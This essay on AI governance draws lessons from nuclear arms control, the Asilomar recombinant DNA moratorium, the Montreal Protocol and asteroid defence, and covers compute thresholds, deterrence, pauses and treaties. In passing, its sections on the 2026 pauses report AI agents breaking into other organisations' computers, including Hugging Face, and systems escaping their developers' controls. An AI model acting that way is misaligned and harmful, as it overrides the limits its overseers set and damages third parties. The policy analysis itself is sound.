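The lack of a threshold is the most serious problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 64,000 chips to train would take 1,000 of the same kind. An agency would have to keep lowering its limit until it was inspecting ordinary businesses. Controls on the chips used to train a model also come too late once someone has released its weights.

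Nuclear technology had a milder version of this problem. The wartime methods of enriching uranium needed some of the largest factories ever built. After the war, small teams developed centrifuges that were about 50 times more efficient, which let countries enrich uranium in plants that were much easier to hide. A bomb still needed about the same amount of uranium, but enriching it took far less effort. The IAEA remained useful because centrifuges need special parts and leave traces that inspectors can look for.

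Early attempts to control the supply of uranium are another useful precedent. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. This hindered the Soviet programme, but low-grade ore is common, and uranium that the Soviets found in defeated Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Restrictions on chips will probably also delay a determined country without preventing it from catching up.

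Hatz found that most studies of an IAEA for AI stress its limits, but Mauricio Baker, whose work she reviewed, is more hopeful. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. That is plausible for very large projects in known data centres, but it would not reassure anyone who thinks a single hidden project could end in disaster.

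### Deterrence and sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can survive a surprise attack with enough weapons left to destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first. No nuclear power has used the bomb on another, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests that this is partly due to luck.

When the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. His generals wanted to invade. They did not know that more than 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, four times their estimate, with nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. On 27 October American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on board, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, another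 senior officer, helped calm him. The Soviets removed the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a version of deterrence for AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason as follows:

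1. A country that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rival powers would therefore not let a country get close to building one.
3. They could stop it by sabotage, cyberattacks or, in the end, missiles aimed at its data centres.
4. Since each power knows this, none will make an all-out attempt.

Three defence analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a country to strike before it has been harmed. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued that governments might not know how much progress a rival had made, and could not be confident that an attack would stop it. The rival's researchers might have copied the model elsewhere, and they would still know how to train another.

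Spying on a rival's AI projects could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 50 large projects is a real attempt at dominance, and that spies identify 90 per cent of those but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of ordinary projects. About 84 per cent of their alarms would be false. Nuclear powers have had false alarms too. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a mistake. He could reason that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and radar would soon have shown whether any were coming. An intelligence officer who suspects a secret training run might have no comparable check.

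Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by building a larger, secret programme, which inspectors found ten years later. A computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran installed more. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Sabotage sometimes delayed these programmes, but the threat of it did not persuade either country to give them up.

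Supporters of MAIM can answer that large data centres are harder to hide or bury than centrifuges, that delay is valuable if governments use it to negotiate, and that an AI race without deterrence might be worse. But Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the countries that attacked them, whereas the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre might therefore start the kind of war deterrence is meant to prevent.

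### From the hotline to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

During the Cuban missile crisis, official messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broadcast his final offer on the radio to save time. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", in June 1963. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the governments could not agree on how to check for them.

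The United States and China have begun similar talks about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

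The channel for incidents is probably the more useful part, at least at first. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers from an American data centre, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered it. Neither side has to trust the other's promises or inspect its laboratories to use a channel, but somebody has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

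Nothing announced in September limits what the United States or China may build. The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow set no limits either, but the two governments signed the test ban treaty within two months. They could move that quickly because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened them and they had already spent years negotiating over testing. American and Chinese officials have had no similar scare or long negotiations over AI, and they would first have to find a limit that both sides can check.

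### Hatz's 43 studies

Hatz has made the most systematic attempt to find out what scholars do with these comparisons. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English that use nuclear history or strategy to draw lessons for AI, added others from their reference lists, and ended up with 43. She sorted them by the problem they address:

- the early development and control of a new technology
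- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within one country

Studies of domestic regulation were the most optimistic. Some recommend a rule from nuclear power, under which a company must show that certain risks from its activities stay below a set level. The rule works for reactors partly because engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI companies can apply it to ordinary faults that they can count, but they would lack data on loss of control, as Tegmark did.

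Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons against the common criticism that the two are too different. Hatz argues that much of its value does not depend on close similarity, because it gives people concepts for thinking about strategy, helps them identify policies that won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

She left out works that discuss the analogy without drawing recommendations from it. This suits a review of lessons, but it means most of the writers she covers already thought nuclear history offered some. Her review is good evidence of how they use the comparison, but much weaker evidence that using it improves policy.

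Her claim holds up best for concepts. A critic can compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction to show that MAIM threatens a first strike, while mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation. But because the names are similar, readers could credit MAIM with some of mutual assured destruction's reputation for having kept the peace.

The claim that warnings depend on the differences between AI and nuclear weapons is only partly right. It holds for some, such as the one about inspecting software, but others depend on similarities. The Baruch Plan is a warning against locking in one country's lead in AI only if rivals would resent this for the same reasons the Soviets did. Ord's warning about spies depends on AI secrets being at least as hard to keep as atomic ones.

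The comparison with nuclear weapons makes bold proposals possible to discuss, but fiction can do that too. Wells's novel helped Szilard imagine atomic war before anyone knew how to build a bomb. Widening the range of ideas also doesn't help separate the good ones from the bad. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China cited the Manhattan Project as the model for a national programme to build AGI.

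## Recombinant DNA and research moratoria as precedents

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret in 1939 but failed because a team in Paris published anyway. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments on genes, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. Time's *Doomsday* noted that scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since 1939. People who hope that AI researchers will hold back often cite the 1974 moratorium, and MIRI asked Katja Grace to find out whether the usual story about it is true.

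### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. He planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), one of Berg's students described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg. Pollack feared that the virus's genes would get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg thought the fear was exaggerated, but he couldn't rule out the risk, and he postponed the next step.

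Two years later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. Biologists who heard his talk voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

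The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together, both signed, so some of those asking for the pause had a good deal to lose from it.

### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume paused recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

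| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joins DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism that seems unlikely to cause more disease | Restricted access; no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Could well produce something harmful | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria |
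| High | Could do severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments, including those that copied toxin genes or used DNA from highly dangerous germs, were too dangerous for any of these levels. The organisers admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and expected to revise the rules as they learned more.

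The weakened bacteria probably did most to make agreement possible. Participants realised they could breed strains that would hardly survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would matter much less. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

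The NIH soon decided that it had been too strict. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the agency relaxed the rules in 1978, twice in 1980, and again in 1981, when it exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, had by then proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding.

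### What became of the danger

Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research did not accidentally produce any new epidemic germs. Biologists later learned that microbes take up foreign DNA all the time in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, concluded that the dangers the scientists set out to avert were almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known this in 1975.

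A precaution can be sensible even if the danger proves unreal. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disease that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. The pause delayed a few lines of research by about seven months, at a time when nobody had a product to sell. Distillations reports that when Berg was asked in 1977 whether he would do the same again, he said it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would say now.

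Because the danger wasn't real, the episode can't show whether the precautions would have worked. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. She also points out that the value of a precaution depends on what it is meant to prevent. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. Precautions against a superintelligence would have to prevent even one escape.

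### Why everybody complied

Asilomar supports an argument that scientists can restrain themselves before any disaster:

1. In 1974 biologists saw a possible danger in their own work before it had hurt anyone.
2. They stopped the riskiest experiments voluntarily, and everybody complied until they had agreed on precautions.
3. AI researchers also see a possible danger in their own work.
4. So AI researchers can stop too.

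The first two premises are true. But the conclusion follows only if the conditions that made the biologists comply also exist in AI, and several things made compliance easier for the biologists.

Martin Rees suspects that the small size of the recombinant DNA field made a voluntary agreement easier to reach, and that competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. An agreement on AI would be easier in one respect, because only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes in 1974. But those companies are in at least two rival countries, and more companies can match a given system as methods improve and chips get cheaper.

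There was also little money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the pause, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, but any profits were far off. The industry later followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and Grace found that it did so more rigorously than most universities, because it had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Berg thinks the prospect of an industry also made people lose interest in banning the research. So commercial pressure need not make companies careless, but it makes them much less willing to stop. AI companies may well accept audits and better security for the same reasons, but still refuse to give up a product.

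The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants from anyone who broke them. Nobody enforced the pause itself, and professional reputation probably mattered more than public funding in getting biologists to observe it. An academic biologist gains almost nothing from an experiment until it appears in a journal, and publication would have exposed anyone who ignored the letter. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a training run it keeps secret.

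The biologists could describe the recombinant DNA experiments they wanted to postpone, so a laboratory knew in advance whether it was about to do one. They were partly guessing about the risks, but they had long experience with germs and knew that an organism contained in a laboratory would infect few people. AI developers often discover what a system can do only after training it. They also earn most of their money by letting millions of people use their systems, rather than by containing them.

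Asilomar is more fairly described as self-restraint under threat of outside control than as purely voluntary. On the last night of the conference, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained the legal liability the biologists might face if their work harmed anyone. By most accounts this frightened them, and the next day they produced their recommendations. Many also wanted to head off legislation, with good reason. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, though none passed.

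Grace assessed Asilomar against a set of features that make work on AI safety look unlikely to succeed, such as a novel danger and few chances to learn from mistakes. She found that the two cases shared most of these features but had two large differences. Eminent biologists led the Asilomar effort, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk in 2015, and the biologists faced experiments they could already do rather than dangers fifteen years away. Both differences have since narrowed. Eminent AI researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and by 2026 AI companies were dealing with systems that had already escaped their controls.

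Less encouragingly, she found that Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser of the conference, had all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his own worries if they had threatened his research. Any AI company that believes it is more careful than its rivals has reason to take this seriously.

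### Who was not in the room

The organisers kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the scientists limited the discussion to the risks they knew best and then expected everyone else to defer to them. Americans dominated the meeting, and nobody came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

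Berg and Baltimore defend the narrow agenda, saying the Asilomar conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. Sixteen journalists attended, so calling it private is a little unfair. But most of the people who decided whether the research was safe enough wanted to do it. The organisers hoped to avoid a vote on their recommendations, and held one only because participants insisted.

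*CRISPR Democracy* links the meeting's narrow agenda to the later fight over genetically modified crops, because the meeting never considered the effects of deliberately releasing altered organisms. That seems a failure of foresight, but it probably did less to cause the fight than the essay implies, since the crops reached Europe just as people there were losing trust in food regulators over mad cow disease. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, makes the broader claim that scientific self-regulation of this kind wins acceptance at first but eventually produces distrust.

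Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, give some idea of what a more open process might have done. In 1976 the city council temporarily banned the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board spent months questioning experts, then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Its decision is evidence against the assumption that the public will always ban what it doesn't understand. Cambridge is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Luis Campos, a historian who studies the episode, thinks people who govern AI can learn from it, according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

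### Bird flu and mirror bacteria

Later pauses in biology have gone less smoothly. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn how a pandemic might begin. Research that gives an organism new abilities in this way is called gain-of-function research. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review system, which examined only a handful of projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for the most dangerous work.

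Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, acknowledge that such episodes seem to show that scientists can't regulate themselves, but use the history of the NIH guidelines to argue that they can. However, recombinant DNA and flu research differ in what scientists can learn from experience. Biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA because thousands of experiments had produced nothing harmful. Flu researchers know that some of their viruses could be harmful, and the dispute is about how often one might escape and whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

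When accidents are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that each of 20 laboratories has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. Together they have about a 2 per cent chance a year, which is alarming, but they would still have about an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accident. Supporters and critics of the research could both think that such a decade supports their view. AI companies may end up in the same position, since years without a catastrophe would be poor evidence that a more capable system is safe.

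Mirror life is a more hopeful case. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building bacteria from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants almost unopposed, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not attack them. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody try to make such bacteria unless research shows that they would be safe.

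They thought that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, so the agreement is an example of the early action that Grace did not find at Asilomar. It also required little sacrifice, because few laboratories wanted to make mirror bacteria and none could. It will not be seriously tested until someone is able to make them.

One person can break a voluntary agreement, as happened with the editing of human embryos. In 2015 Berg, Baltimore and others called for a halt to genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Nearly all his colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The halt has otherwise largely held, which is a partial success for embryo editing because each violation harms only a few people. The same record would not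 be reassuring if the one violation produced a mirror bacterium or a hostile superintelligence, which could harm far more people.

### Returning to Asilomar

AI researchers have deliberately borrowed from this history. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom spoke there about controlling AI. The conference produced 23 principles, which thousands of researchers signed. They include that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict controls.

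The 2017 meeting copied the first one's location and its idea of scientists taking responsibility, but left out what had made it effective. Nobody had stopped any work beforehand, and the principles were easy to sign because they did not require signatories to postpone any specific experiment.

The same institute proposed a moratorium in 2023, which no leading company observed. In an open letter, it called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, cited the Asilomar principles, and gave gain-of-function research as an example of a technology that society had paused before. Most of the signatories did not train such systems, so they were asking other people to pause their work, whereas several signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had been about to do the experiments themselves.

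Anthropic's 2023 safety policy borrowed the idea of matching containment to risk. It set out levels modelled loosely on those of biological laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more capable systems, and promised to pause if the safeguards fell behind. According to Semafor, the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic evidently thought it could lose much more to a rival than the few months a biologist could lose in 1974.

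In February 2025, for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, Campos and the biologist Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The group was twice as large as in 1975 and came from a much wider range of countries, which addresses one of the historians' complaints. A larger, more international group also makes a binding agreement harder to reach, and this time there was no moratorium for the participants to lift.

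### The pauses of 2026

The idea of a deliberate slowdown returned in 2026 with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which he published on 12 September. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. This does not require either company to slow down. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

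By then both companies had paused some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September OpenAI announced a broader halt, covering much of the training and testing of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards.

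| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientists paused before any accident | Companies paused after their systems had done damage |
| Every laboratory stopped the same experiments | Each company chose what to stop, and most did not stop |
| An international meeting decided when to resume | Each company decided for itself |
| Nobody had a product to sell | Companies were competing for customers and investors |
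| A public funder could enforce the rules that followed | Investors and customers provide most of the money |

These pauses are still better evidence of restraint than the 2017 principles, because the companies gave up something they wanted. They also came before any disaster on the scale that the 2023 statement described. But the biologists stopped work that had gone well as far as they knew, while a company that has just lost control of its own software has ordinary commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair it.

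Rules followed the pauses of 2026, as they had in 1976. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, so the signatories had less reason than the biologists to fear that Congress would act if they did not. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

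The government could give the accord some of the force of the NIH guidelines by making compliance a condition of something the companies want, such as federal contracts. It would have less influence over the companies than the NIH had over researchers, because the NIH paid for most of the research it regulated, while the leading AI companies could probably do without the government's business.

A closer copy of the 1974 letter would name a few kinds of experiment, such as letting an AI system train its successor without human review, and ask every laboratory to postpone them until an open meeting had agreed on safeguards. Berg's committee kept its list short partly to make it easier for others to accept, and AI companies would also find a short list much easier to accept than a general halt. A biologist who ignored the letter would have revealed it by publishing the results, but journals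 do not print the details of companies' training runs, so the companies would still need some way to check on one another.

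## Ozone depletion, asteroids and the 2008 financial crisis as precedents

The biologists of 1974 could stop their experiments on their own, but most global dangers require governments to act. Governments protected the ozone layer fairly quickly, took decades to organise a proper search for dangerous asteroids, and failed to prevent the 2008 financial crash. Comparing these cases suggests what makes governments act in time.

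### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland called for a boycott even though they had no measurements of ozone loss. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the effects of the boycott and the later Montreal Protocol.

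Interest then faded. Estimates of the eventual damage fell, and around 1980 DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped most of its research into substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed on a treaty that required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

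By the time anyone reported the ozone hole, the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was eleven years old and the UN Environment Programme had already begun to respond, as IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) points out. Scientists announced the measurements that firmly tied the hole to CFCs two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole surely added to the pressure on the negotiators, but they were acting largely on a theory. People who cite the protocol often simplify this history. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to develop advanced AI, says that scientists discovered CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer and governments then agreed to phase them out.

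The Montreal Protocol also started smaller than its reputation suggests. It had 46 signatories when it took effect in 1989 and now has 198 parties. *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention that looks to the treaty for lessons about AI, mistakenly says that all 198 members of the United Nations signed it in 1987. According to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express, Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. Governments began with limited cuts and tightened them as they gained confidence.

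Since the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, its parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it banned. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. *A 36-year-old treaty is slowing the Arctic meltdown* (Fickling, 2023) cites an estimate that the treaty will prevent 443 million skin cancers in the United States alone, 2.3 million of them fatal. Jonah Sinick looked at the case only briefly for MIRI, which thought it might be an example of policy-makers solving a global problem surprisingly quickly.

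### What made Montreal possible

The damage to the ozone layer was eventually visible in satellite pictures, and both the pictures and the threat of skin cancer were easy to understand. The people most at risk were fair-skinned voters in the rich countries that made most of the CFCs. The American government estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs would be more than 60 times the cost even if no other country joined in. This made ozone a much easier collective action problem than AI, because a country that gives up superintelligence alone is still exposed to any that other countries build.

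AI agents have also done visible damage, most obviously in the attack on Hugging Face. The ozone hole was an early stage of the process scientists were predicting, but experts disagree about whether a break-in by today's agents is an early stage of losing control to a superintelligence. A sceptic can treat it as an ordinary security failure, and a company can fix the particular fault and carry on.

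*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists substitutes for CFCs among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with a clear scientific consensus and money for poorer countries. Regulation helped produce these substitutes. DuPont resumed its research when it expected regulation, and firm deadlines then made it safe for manufacturers to invest. Governments might hope that a strict rule on AI would encourage safer designs in the same way, but nobody has a way to test a superintelligence as chemists tested the substitutes and engineers tested improved solar panels.

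The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) explains that many of the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and that governments agreed in 2016 to limit them too. Governments had nearly three decades to notice and correct this problem with the substitutes.

Only a few companies produced CFCs, which made an agreement easier to negotiate and enforce. AI chip production looks similarly concentrated. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories worldwide make the main component of advanced AI chips, though he calls this speculative. But CFCs brought DuPont only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements, whereas Nvidia sells little except the chips that a treaty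 would restrict.

Scher illustrates the difference in scale by comparing a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion, but the first figure is sales and the second is market value. Nvidia's sales in its last full year before the talk were about $130 billion, which is still 13 times the CFC market, without counting the companies that buy the chips.

The treaty barred members from trading in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to sign risked losing both its supplies and its customers. From 1990 a fund also paid for poorer countries to switch away from CFCs. Belfield's proposed limits on chip imports would work like the trade rules, and members could also share the benefits of safe AI. This would put strong pressure on most countries, but very little on the United States, or on China if it made enough good chips of its own, so those two would have to want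 the agreement already.

Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air. In the 2010s somebody in eastern China was releasing large amounts of a banned gas, CFC-11. Scientists identified the source mainly with monitoring stations on the ground, not quickly by satellite as Fickling writes, and the first public report came about six years after the emissions began. A more recent problem is an exemption for chemicals that factories turn into other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Enikos' *Η «επούλωση» της τρύπας του όζοντος κρύβει μία παγίδα* reports a new study which finds that the leaks are larger and could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. The treaty could survive both problems because each tonne of gas does only a little harm, whereas one overlooked project could defeat a treaty on superintelligence.

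### Treaties that cite Montreal

Scher cites the protocol, along with several arms-control treaties, only to show that governments have restricted dangerous things before, and it is a strong enough precedent for that. He warns his audience against concluding that a treaty on AI would be normal or easy.

Unlike Montreal, which started with a partial cut, the treaty he is proposing would start by banning something that leading companies have done for years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the current draft would require monitoring of training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetical operations and prohibit those that use more than 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times the prohibited amount. Countries would also have to declare any group of chips equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a type that companies have bought by the hundred thousand.

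To explain the difference, MIRI's Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it makes sense to brake at once because nobody can see the edge. Starting small and strengthening later suits a danger that grows slowly enough for people to learn. If he is right about the cliff, an AI treaty can't safely copy that approach, even though it contributed most to the Montreal Protocol's success. If he is wrong, an early ban would give up large benefits for little in return, and governments that suspect this will not sign.

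The draft also gives the majority less power than the Montreal Protocol does. Members of the Protocol can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. Under the draft, an executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, would have to approve inspections unanimously, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. It seems unlikely that either would accept binding majority votes on AI.

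Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. Their plan might eventually have an advantage over the ban on CFCs, which a country could gain from breaking in secret. Leaders would have no reason to cheat if they believed, as Scher does, that a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would destroy itself along with everyone else.

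### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Asteroids are a precedent for asking a government to spend money on a danger that sounded ridiculous. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998) found a clear warning about large impacts from as early as 1941, which almost nobody followed up. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues published evidence that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. The next year, NASA held a workshop on whether an asteroid could threaten people. The workshop's chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, never finished the report because he had taken on too much other work.

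Baum and colleagues borrow the astronomers' term "giggle factor" for the tendency to laugh at such a danger instead of assessing it. When US vice-president Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids, columnists made fun of him. In 1992 NASA held a meeting at Los Alamos on how to deflect asteroids, where Edward Teller and other weapons scientists discussed nuclear explosives and even antimatter. The organisers kept reporters out, and the press concluded that cold warriors were looking for work. Chapman, an astronomer who was there, thinks this episode and the ridicule partly explain why NASA wanted little to do with the subject. The official in charge of planetary science also saw asteroid work as competition for his research budget.

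Several things gradually drew more attention to the risk of asteroid impacts. A few members of Congress and their staff had been asking NASA for studies since 1990. In July 1994 the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. In March 1998 an astronomer's mistaken announcement that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 made headlines for a day, and two films about impacts followed that summer. By then NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years.

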